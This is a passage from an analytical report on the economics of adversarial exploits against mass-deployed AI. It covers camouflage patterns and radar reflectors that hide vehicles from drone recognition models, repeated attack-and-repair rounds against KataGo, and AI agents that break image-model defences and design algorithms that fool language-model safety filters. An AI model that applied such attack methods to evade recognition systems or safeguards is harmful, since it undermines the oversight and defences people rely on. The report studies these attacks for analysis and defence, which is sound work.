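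The researchers report these outdoor results as ranges, without a success rate. On edited images, the pattern hid 58 to 75 percent of vehicles from the model it was made for and 45 to 57 percent from other models. Single-colour boards hid at most 11 percent, so the effect came mainly from the computed pattern. The researchers give no price, but a printed foam board surely costs much less than the $1,000 per truck in the invented example.

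Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, had less success. They computed a two-metre roof decal using only colours their printer could reproduce, and tested it in a simulated city. The decal succeeded 69 percent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres against the model it was made for, which labels every pixel as vehicle or background. Its success rate fell to 18 percent at 30 to 40 metres and 4 percent above 50 metres. It raised the failure rate of four models that draw boxes around vehicles by at most 2.6 percentage points more than an ordinary decal of the same size.

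They also tested how much reuse weakens a pattern. A new pattern computed for each of 24 images worked every time, while a printable pattern that had to serve every vehicle and view worked on 42 percent of the same images. The perfect score could not be achieved in war, but the comparison shows that an exploit becomes weaker as it has to cover more cases, which the argument from reuse does not account for.

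The decal failed in all 21 attempts when the team printed it, fixed it to die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to 21 to 49 metres. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13 percent, and the team warns against treating the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

Many recent "physical" tests use scale models. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), patterned film on a 1:18 model car fooled three families of detector 66 to 73 percent of the time. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a projector and 18-centimetre printed cars. These tests include real printing and real light, but not mud, vibration or the labour of covering a truck.

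| Trial | Vehicle | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Zhang and colleagues | Jeep | Up to about 30 m | Models saw two objects instead of one |
| Du and colleagues | Three cars | About 40 and 60 m | Confidence fell 25–80% |
| Long and colleagues | Cars | 10 to 90–100 m | Hidden from camera and heat sensor; no success rate |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Die-cast models | Equivalent to 21–49 m | No success in 21 attempts |

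The trials used different cameras, patterns and detectors, so they don't give a single maximum range. They suggest that RAND's limit of 100 feet was specific to its equipment and patterns. A board that fits on a car roof can sometimes work at the heights where small drones fly.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's Zhang and colleagues had another reason to doubt that patterns could protect a moving vehicle. A pattern that works in 99 percent of video frames still lets the model recognise the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. They considered that enough for a clever program to track the vehicle.

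The arithmetic is right, but it relies on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Successive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show almost the same picture, so a pattern that hides an object in one frame will usually hide it in the next.

The chance that a truck goes unrecognised depends heavily on whether the model's errors are independent from frame to frame. Suppose a drone watches a truck for one minute, or 1,800 frames, and its model recognises the truck in 1 percent of frames on average. If every frame were an independent trial, the chance that the model never recognised the truck would be 0.99^1800, or about one in 70 million. If the view changes enough to matter only once a second, there are 60 independent trials and the chance is 55 percent. If it changes every ten seconds, the chance is 94 percent. If all the frames succeed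 or fail together, it is 99 percent. When errors cluster this way, most trucks get through unseen and a few are visible throughout. The deceiver benefits in the same way when identical drones all miss the same truck.

The trials suggest that errors cluster. Du and colleagues found large differences between cars and between sun and shade, and neither the car nor the lighting changes from one frame to the next. Shrestha and colleagues calculated their margins of error by vehicle instead of by image, because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent.

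An isolated detection also has to stand out from false alarms. If the program waited for three detections in a row, and errors really were independent, it would take more than nine hours on average. A better program could link scattered detections that fit the path of a single truck, which is probably what the RAND team had in mind.

But clustering can also hurt the deceiver. A drone approaching at low height sees a truck's roof at a shallow angle, where the patterns of both Long and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues stopped working. It might then recognise the truck in every frame for several seconds, which is more useful than recognising it in a single frame now and then. RAND's figure of 99 percent was also generous, since none of these reusable patterns came close to it. So a moving drone may well find the truck, but the time it takes depends on how the view changes and can't be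 estimated well from the frame rate.

### Radar reflectors and altered voices

Paint does not affect radar images. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image by combining echoes that a moving aircraft collects along its path, and it works at night and through vegetation. A deceiver can disturb the image with a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles and send the radar pulse straight back. A reflector one foot wide can return as strong an echo as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres.

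The RAND team tested reflectors in a computer simulation. They trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images, and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A detection is correct only if the model draws its box in the right place and names the right type. The score for each type combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of real vehicles it finds, over a range of confidence levels. The final score is the average over all types, so a score of 57 doesn't mean that the model finds 57 percent of vehicles.

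The model scored 57 percent on ordinary images and 32 percent when each vehicle had a reflector at its centre. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. Part of the drop could come from vehicles that the model found but misnamed, and those vehicles wouldn't be hidden. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56 percent, so retraining removed nearly all of the reflectors' benefit. The researchers didn't test larger reflectors, which they expect could blot out a whole scene. But a bright spot attracts attention, and the operator may send a camera to inspect it.

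Reflectors are easy to find, cheap to buy and easy to move, so F and c are both low. In this simulation, retraining defeated them without raising either. RAND's Zhang and colleagues concluded more generally that an exploit "can only be used once" if the operator discovers it. One successful retraining against one simple trick is weak support for that general rule. The researchers expected a repair to take days or weeks to develop and hours to distribute, but said the time it takes to notice an exploit depends on luck and spot checks.

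In their last experiment, on intercepted speech, a program correctly identified Mandarin speakers 82 percent of the time on average. A computed exploit, which added static too faint to notice, lowered this to 70 percent. Ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the recording's sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second, lowered it to 32 percent. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 percent seriously reduced accuracy, though a listener would not hear the difference. The computed exploit also failed when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, because the noise this introduced ruined it.

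This suits the argument from reuse better than any painted pattern does. An army that builds a lower sampling rate into its radios would pay almost nothing for each further message and would hardly need to search for the exploit. But the operator can counter it just as cheaply by converting every recording to the same low rate before analysing it, or by training the program on many rates. The researchers could also tell the crudely altered recordings from normal ones by their statistical properties. They noted that newer computed exploits had begun to work over the air, mostly in quiet laboratories.

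### Adding sensors

An operator can raise the cost of hiding each object by combining sensors. A truck that has to hide from a camera, a heat sensor and radar needs a visual pattern, something to alter its heat and something to alter its radar echo, and the deceiver has to buy all three for every truck. Radar-absorbing paint alone is so expensive that RAND's Zhang and colleagues thought armies unlikely to use it on ground vehicles.

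How much this helps depends on how the operator combines the sensors' results. Suppose each countermeasure has a 0.9 chance of fooling its sensor, independently of the others. If recognition by any one sensor is enough to flag a truck, a truck with all three countermeasures escapes 73 percent of the time, and a truck missing one is always flagged. If two of the three sensors have to agree, the truck with all three escapes 97 percent of the time, and it would still escape 81 percent of the time without the radar countermeasure.

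A majority vote therefore lets the deceiver skip the most expensive item. The stricter rule, acting on any single sensor, causes more false alarms. If each sensor wrongly flags one empty scene in 100, the stricter rule produces about 3 false alarms per 100 scenes, compared with about 3 per 10,000 for a majority vote.

The per-object cost may not rise at all if one object can fool two sensors, as the foam board of Long and colleagues does. Its colours absorb different amounts of sunlight, so the pattern appears in heat as well as in visible light. They estimate the surface temperature as

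T = (αG/(εσ) + T₀⁴)^(1/4)

where T₀ is the air temperature, G is the strength of the sunlight, α is the share of it that the colour absorbs, ε is the material's emissivity (how readily it gives off heat) and σ is a physical constant. Black absorbs about 90 percent of sunlight and white about 20 percent. At night G is zero, so every colour settles at air temperature and the heat pattern disappears. The operator can defeat this board by flying after dark.

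*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around that. A surface gives off heat in proportion to its emissivity times the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90 gives off six times as much heat as coated aluminium with an emissivity of 0.15 at the same temperature. A mosaic of such materials keeps its thermal contrast by day and night. In simulation and on edited images, the mosaics fooled their target models 64 to 86 percent of the time and other models 36 to 63 percent of the time. But metal also reflects heat from its surroundings, which the simulation treats as minor, and the team reports no outdoor trial. Each vehicle would also need several materials cut and fitted instead of one printed board.

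Several sensors can fail at once even when no one is trying to deceive them. The RAND report examines the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times, each time discarding its record of her movement. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

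RAND's Zhang and colleagues conclude that a case that is unusual for one sensor can also be unusual for another. They recommend software that keeps following an object even when its label changes. In a drone, this would help against patterns that work only from some angles, because the software would keep track of a truck it had recognised a moment earlier.

They also suggest a cheaper measure that needs no new sensor. The operator enlarges and shrinks each image and runs models suited to different scales, so a pattern has to work at every scale. This was a good defence against the patches of 2022, but Long and colleagues have since trained their patterns on vehicles at many scales, which is probably one reason the patterns worked over such a wide range of distances.

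Extra sensors also add to the price of every drone. A heat camera may be worth adding to an expensive surveillance aircraft but not to a small drone that flies once and explodes. The operator could instead put good sensors on a few aircraft and use them to check ground that the cheap drones classify as empty.

### Which costs return

Much of the deceiver's spending is one-time, including the cost of photographing vehicles from the air, measuring how printed colours behave in heat and writing the software that computes patterns.

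Fitting a pattern is a recurring expense, because someone has to put it in the right place on every truck. When Huang and colleagues stopped optimising the position of their mosaic, its success against heat sensors fell from about 77 percent to less than 19 percent. Colour can be another recurring expense. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that many computed patterns need colours that are hard to make with real pigments and fabrics, and proposes patterns that use a limited camouflage palette instead.

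The deceiver gets less for the money when drones look from farther away. The simulated success rates of Shrestha and colleagues imply that the $2 million exploit in the invented example pays for itself at the 30th truck when drones fly below 30 metres, but only at the 770th when they fly above 50 metres. This assumes that a single drone looks at each truck and would certainly have found it unpainted. The operator can make the drones fly higher by altering a flight plan, provided that their cameras still recognise trucks from the greater height. The deceiver can respond with a larger pattern, but that costs more per truck, and the size of the roof soon limits it.

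Changes in season and terrain also add costs. Snow can cover a roof board, and a pattern computed for a green field may not work in a desert. An army can compute one pattern for many settings, but it will be less reliable. The mosaics of Huang and colleagues succeeded 54 to 59 percent of the time across simulated snow, desert and city nights, compared with 64 to 82 percent on one set of ordinary drone images. An army that wants the higher rate has to compute a new pattern for each setting and refit every truck.

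## Experiments with repeated attack and repair

Exploits and repairs are both easy to copy, so copying alone favours neither side. The balance depends more on the resources each side needs to produce the next exploit or repair, and on how long an exploit works before it is repaired. The fullest measurements of these resources come from the board game Go, where researchers repeatedly attacked a program, repaired it and attacked it again.

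### A blind spot in a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move.

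Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters, which is roughly the access an army has after capturing a working drone. Their first exploit made KataGo pass its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Finding the exploit took 20 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The exploit won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the exploit lost all 1,000 test games.

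Wang and colleagues attacked the repaired version and found a more serious weakness. Their new attack program got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack program won 97 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It won 72 percent of 50 games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet it was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. Finding the exploit took about 2,200 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

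People could also learn the exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the exploit against several other leading programs.

The attack program itself transferred poorly. It won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. It chose its moves as if every opponent played like KataGo, whereas a person who understood the idea could adjust it to each opponent. Transfer rates measured with a fixed exploit may therefore understate what a deceiver who understands the weakness can do.

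### Three defences, each broken again

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring exploit was already under way. By May 2023, the original attack program won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack program for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

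Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence further and tried two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). By December 2023 KataGo had had a year of the special training, but a new ring exploit still beat it in 65 percent of games. A different kind of exploit, which got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, won 91 percent of games at a lower search setting. The developers added both exploits to the training, and the exploits' win rates fell to 3 percent and zero respectively. The researchers needed only 293 more GPU-days to produce another ring exploit, which won 75 percent of games.

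For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and repair themselves. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest exploit until its results stopped improving, then trained the attack program against the new version. The final version could beat all the earlier exploits, but the ninth exploit won 59 percent of games against it. The repairs also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original won 66 percent of its games against the final version.

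The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its usual design, a convolutional network, evaluates groups of stones by local patterns and so misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new program that used a transformer, a design common in language models. It reached the level of top professionals, but a ring exploit adapted to it won 78 percent of games against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, which the programs share.

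| Version attacked | Positions searched per move | Exploit's win rate | Attacker's computation as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring exploit | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, two-stone exploit | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, ninth exploit | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
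| After nine rounds, separate search | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first share is 10 percent instead of 14 because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The last share is high because they trained the transformer program for only 563 GPU-days, while adapting the ring exploit to it took about 410.

### What each round cost

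Most of these shares are small because they compare the compute used for the exploit with the compute used to train the entire program, nearly all of which went into playing good Go. An operator that already has a working model needs to know how much compute the repair alone takes. In the nine-round experiment, the repairs took 282 GPU-days in total and the exploits took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

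The ratio varied from about 4 in the first round to about 150 in the fourth. It is a loose measure because the researchers decided when to stop each search, three of the nine exploits worked poorly, and a better method would probably have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round. Still, the repair took less compute than the exploit in every round.

KataGo's developers probably had a similar advantage. Training the program took about 8,000 GPU-days between December 2023 and May 2024, but only a few tenths of a percent of the games started from the special positions. If those games took about as much computation as the others, the repair took a few tens of GPU-days, compared with the 293 the researchers used for the exploit that defeated it.

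The attackers needed far more resources per round but still had a working exploit at the end. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. That is right if a program has to withstand every exploit, but cost imposition requires only that exploits take enough resources to develop, and by that standard the Go results are less discouraging.

But repair took few resources only because the researchers already had the attack program, so KataGo could play against each exploit as often as its training required. An operator that wants to repair a flaw before an enemy uses it must first find the exploit, and so must pay for both the search and the repair.

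Nine rounds of repair did not clearly increase the computing time needed to find the next exploit. The researchers ran a separate search for an exploit, without access to the intermediate versions of the program. After 500 GPU-days, the resulting attack won more than 60 percent of games when KataGo searched 256 positions per move, which was faster progress than the original search had made against the unrepaired program. But its win rate stalled at 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, so the repairs worked much better, at least against this exploit, when the program searched more.

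### Repairing an exploit and repairing its class

The ring exploits differed in the ring's size and position and in the arrangement of stones inside it. To a human player they are all the same trick, and the answer is always to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on but kept misjudging slightly different ones.

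Nobody has fully explained why. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity differed mainly in a few parts of one layer, and the special training had changed those same parts. The training therefore seems to have changed the relevant parts of the network without producing a general rule, possibly because a narrow response was enough to win the training games. The repairs did narrow the attackers' options, since one of the later exploits worked only when the attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time.

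The rule against early passing, by contrast, forbade an entire class of exploit that engineers could describe in one sentence, and it left KataGo about as strong as before. Engineers can't write a similar rule covering every paint pattern that makes a truck look like part of a field, but they can still act against the whole class by adding a sensor that paint doesn't affect. Retraining on examples, as RAND's team did with radar reflectors, may protect only against those examples and close variants.

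A broad repair can become a target. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended a simulated self-driving car for eight rounds. In each round, one defence program faced five attack programs. In the second round, all five attacks kept the car from finishing its route. The defending agent found that they all affected the car's controls in the same way, so it wrote a backup driver that took over at that point. The car finished every run in the third round. In the fourth, an attack made the backup driver switch itself off, and the car crashed.

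Over the eight rounds, the car finished 18 of 40 runs. The defence did worse in a parallel experiment with a simulated walking robot, which reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against attacks that could stop it when it had no defence. The attackers could send messages inside the robots' software, which is far more access than someone gets by painting a truck. The team ran each eight-round experiment only once.

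### Larger models and more computation

The Go experiments compared the two sides at particular levels of spending. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured what happens as both sides spend more. They used language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters for tasks such as recognising spam, and defended them by repeatedly training them on successful attacks. Let D be the computation spent on defence and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time. For each size of model, A grew roughly as

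A ∝ D^b, with b less than 1

If b were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double what the attacker had to spend. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think the advantage could eventually shift to defenders if models are large enough.

The result is only indirect evidence about reuse, because the attacker in these tests ran a new search for every message. A is therefore a cost per object, like c, whereas the search for a reusable exploit is part of F.

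The repairs also had limits like those in Go. The attacks worked by adding text to a message, and the training taught models to resist text added at the end. Larger models also resisted most attacks that put the text slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted text at the beginning.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for defenders. The computation needed to reduce an attack's success rate to 10 percent grew with the model's size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed only about four times as much. This computation fell from about 0.3 percent of that used in original training for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. But the attack's strength was fixed, so the result doesn't account for an attacker who responds by strengthening the attack.

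Larger image models also tend to resist attacks better. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. It was nearly 50 percent for small models and under 15 percent for the largest. These attacks used noise, masks and other distortions, so they resemble crude paint more than a pattern computed against a particular model. Extra computation while a model is in use can help too, as more search helped KataGo. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this extra computation helps most when the attacked image still resembles the model's training data.

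All of this gives large models with more computing time an advantage over the small models on cheap drones. An operator could send images to a larger model on the ground, but only while the radio link works.

### Whether AI makes exploits cheaper to find

Breaking a new defence used to require an expert to study it and adapt an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. It used 51 working versions of published defences for image classifiers and 24 simplified versions written for a training course. An agent succeeded if it cut a defended classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. In the first tests, the best agent broke 21 percent of the real defences, and another agent broke 75 percent of the simplified ones.

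Attacking each defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. The cheapest agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 6 of the 51 real defences, at about $4 per success. The agents often failed because a defence's code was untidy or outdated. For example, none of them broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library. Those defences may have held because they were awkward to run, and that difficulty gives little lasting protection.

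In the final version, which Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, the agents together broke 37 percent of the real defences and 87 percent of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the real ones. Those models are now more than a year old, so the scores are best read as a minimum.

Newer agents can also improve attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and other models designed algorithms for attacking language models whose parameters the attacker has. Their best algorithm fooled a safety filter on 80 percent of test requests, compared with 48 percent for the best of more than 30 earlier methods. Another of their algorithms succeeded 100 percent of the time against a model specially trained to ignore malicious instructions, even though the agents had developed it on unrelated models. The best earlier method succeeded 82 percent of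 the time. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known ideas, and the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks, but an army could also draw on the published literature.

For image models, AI agents save less than these results suggest, because searching for an exploit was already cheap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms have long broken image-model defences far better than people could. Agents mainly save the expert work of adapting an algorithm to each defence. The deceiver still has to pay for photography and outdoor tests. If half of the invented deceiver's $2 million discovery cost is software work, and AI makes that half free, the exploit pays for itself at the 21st truck instead of the 41st.

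The operator's own efforts still affect how much it costs to find an exploit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of finding a reusable exploit against a chatbot's safeguards at $58 for the weakest of four leading models and more than $14,000 for the strongest two.

AI can also speed up repair, though perhaps not as much as it speeds up attack. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave agents 250 tasks that involved finding and fixing security flaws in ordinary software without being told what the flaws were. The best agent succeeded on 67 percent of tasks at the first attempt and 79 percent within four, but an attacker needs only one of the flaws that remain.

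With recognition models, the same tool can serve both sides more directly, because each exploit that an operator's agents find becomes a training example for the repair. Tseng and colleagues spent most of their computation on finding exploits, so a more efficient search would have let them run many more rounds. But AI does not remove the delays in testing and delivering updates, and more examples do not guarantee that the model will learn the whole class of exploits.

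### One round of the accounts

The hypothetical deceiver spends $2 million to find an exploit and nets $49,000 for each truck it protects. Suppose it protects three trucks a day, and the operator takes 20 days to notice the exploit and another 10 to retrain the model, test it and update the drones. In those 30 days the deceiver protects 90 trucks and gains $4.4 million, or $2.4 million after paying for the search.

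If the Go ratio of 18 to 1 applied, the repair would cost the operator about $110,000. The exploit saves half of the 90 trucks from destruction, which is worth $4.5 million to the deceiver, or $150,000 for each day that it works. The whole repair therefore costs less than one day of exposure, and the operator should prefer a repair that arrives a day sooner to one that is free. If the operator cut the total delay from 30 days to 13, the deceiver would protect only 39 trucks and would not recover the cost of the search.

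The next round may be harder for the operator, because attackers in Go who started from an earlier exploit needed much less computation than the original search. Three successive ring exploits against KataGo took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 additional GPU-days, or 13 to 52 percent of the original 2,223. At those rates, the deceiver's next exploit would cost between $264,000 and $1.04 million, which the deceiver would recover between the second and the eighth day. A repair that covered the whole class would force the deceiver to start again at the full cost, which takes 14 days to recover. A broad repair would therefore give an operator that can't react within two days more time to respond before the deceiver breaks even.

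An incomplete update is also risky. In the nine-round experiment, exploits trained against later versions of KataGo usually beat the earlier versions too. A drone that has missed the last few repairs may therefore be vulnerable to the newest exploit as well as the old ones.

### From game boards to sensors

The Go attackers could play against each repaired version as soon as it was ready, for as many games as they had the resources to run. Repeated attempts made a large difference in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a test of attacks on AI agents. Attackers with a single attempt succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, while those who could see the responses and try again over 15 rounds succeeded 8 to 19 percent of the time. A deceiver that has never captured a drone is closer to the attackers with a single attempt. It can watch whether its painted trucks survive, but it can't easily tell whether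 the paint, the weather or luck saved them.

A captured drone allows unlimited private tests, but only of the version it carries. Once the operator repairs the model, the deceiver has to capture another copy before it can look for exploits properly again. In Go, an exploit trained against one version usually won less than 5 percent of games against the next version at moderate search settings, so the old copy would be a poor guide to the repaired model. Each repair therefore forces the deceiver to bear the cost and delay of another capture, which the Go attackers never faced. If the operator loses drones every day, the delay may be short.

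The operator also has less information than KataGo's developers had. They knew about every loss because a game of Go ends with a score and leaves a complete record, whereas a drone that misses a truck leaves no such record. When the operator discovers the trick, it may have only a few photographs of one burned vehicle, while KataGo's developers had an opponent they could play thousands of times. The operator can paint its own trucks and photograph them from many angles, but that takes days, and it may not know which features of the pattern fooled the model. The 18-to-1 ratio and a 10-day repair are therefore probably optimistic for a military operator.

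Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easy to defend. The attacker can make only legal moves, and in principle a program can resist tricks without playing worse in ordinary games. An attacker painting a truck has many more choices, although mud, printing and viewing angle rule out some of them. If retraining could not teach a superhuman program to recognise every ring on a board of 361 points, a drone maker has little reason to expect that training on photographs of one pattern will protect its model against the next.

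## Records of flaws in mass-deployed civilian AI

Civilian companies already run AI the way that worried Scharre, with thousands of copies of one model. When such a product fails, outsiders sometimes publish the flaw, and American regulators can make the company state when it first saw the problem and when it finished the repair. These records give dates and vehicle counts, which no army publishes about its drones. Most of the flaws were accidents that nobody was trying to exploit, so they are better evidence of how copies fail together and get repaired than of what a determined deceiver could do.

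### An antivirus bypass, 2019

BlackBerry's Cylance antivirus software used a trained model to judge whether a file was malicious. On 18 July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced a single way of altering malicious files so that the model would score them as harmless. In the announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Skylight reported that this worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 percent of a larger sample of 384.

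BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that the bypass was universal, saying that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gave the reported success rate as about 85 percent and the company's own figure as 50 percent, and concluded that an attacker would need little effort in either case. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can test each altered file privately and discard the ones that fail, which makes the difference between the two rates less important. Someone painting trucks to deceive a drone can run such tests only after capturing a working one.

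This is the closest recorded match to the exploit in the argument from reuse, which takes no effort to use again. Skylight had to take the product apart and study it to find the flaw. After that, altering each additional file took almost no work, and the attacker did not need to rewrite the malicious program. Cylance had thousands of corporate customers, so probably millions of copies were exposed.

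The repair could also be copied quickly. By 21 July, three days after the announcement, the company had fixed the model that scored files on its own servers, and it promised new software for customers' machines within days. According to Panettieri's *BlackBerry Cylance Addresses Security Issue*, the company added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features of a file carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. These changes address a whole class of exploit, as KataGo's rule against early passing did. The Go results give some reason to doubt that they would have withstood a fresh search by the same researchers.

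The three days are counted from the announcement, but the flaw could have been exploited earlier. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that Skylight did not warn the company beforehand, although researchers usually do. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Skylight did withhold one essential detail from the public so that Cylance could repair the product before criminals copied the trick. A criminal group that found the flaw first would have had good reason to keep it secret, and the exploit might have worked for months. In 2025 BlackBerry sold Cylance to Arctic Wolf, another security company, which sells the technology under the name Aurora.

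### Traffic cones, 2023

In July 2023 protesters in San Francisco showed that putting a traffic cone on a driverless taxi's bonnet would stop the car until someone took the cone off. The group, Safe Street Rebel, opposed a plan to let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid services in the city. Its videos spread widely, so anyone with a phone could learn the trick for free. It worked on both companies' cars, although they had developed their driving systems separately.

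Discovering the exploit therefore took almost no money or effort, and it worked from one car to the next. But the protesters never came close to stopping all of the several hundred cars in the city at once, because each car needed its own cone and a person willing to walk up to it. A larger fleet of identical machines is a good defence against an exploit like this, since stopping more of them takes more cones and people. A painted truck, by contrast, costs the same however many drones fly over it.

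The companies also knew about each incident at once, because a stopped taxi is easy to notice, and they could send someone to remove the cone. Waymo called the protests vandalism and said it would report them to the police. Neither company announced a software change to defeat the trick, and such a change may not have been desirable, because a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet ought to stop in case the object is a person. Some exploits last because the behaviour they trigger is right in nearly every other situation. A drone that breaks off its attack whenever it detects possible civilians would have the same weakness, and its operator could remove that weakness only by accepting more strikes on civilians.

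### One defect in every taxi

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the best-documented fleet. One of its early failures is a clear example of identical copies making the same mistake. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo, the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

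Waymo handled that flaw through a safety recall, as it has with later ones. In the United States, a recall is a legal filing in which a company describes a defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns the cars and updates their software itself, so nobody has to take them to a garage. The most recent recalls cover most or all of the fleet.

| Defect | Cars | First listed incident | All cars repaired |
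|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Driving into flooded lanes | 3,791 | Not given here | Interim limits only, by 20 April 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Misreading manual traffic control | 4,488 | Not given here | 6 November 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | In development in late November |

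Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that 100 percent of the 3,871 listed cars had the defect in handling construction zones. It listed only 13 incidents, since a car with the defect drove normally until it met a road closure that triggered it. Twelve of the incidents happened on two days. On 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix five times, and on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

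That clustering supports an important part of the argument from reuse, because different cars that met similar conditions on the same day made the same error rather than erring independently. The low total is less reassuring for a military operator than for Waymo's passengers, because an adversary who learned which conditions trigger the error would recreate them on purpose, while road crews create them by accident.

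### How long the repairs took

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the school-bus defect to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars recognised school buses and stopped for them, but the company had also designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a stopped car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident followed within about a week.

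Waymo found that incident through its own monitoring. In October its engineers noticed that such incidents had become more frequent and traced the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule, and updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

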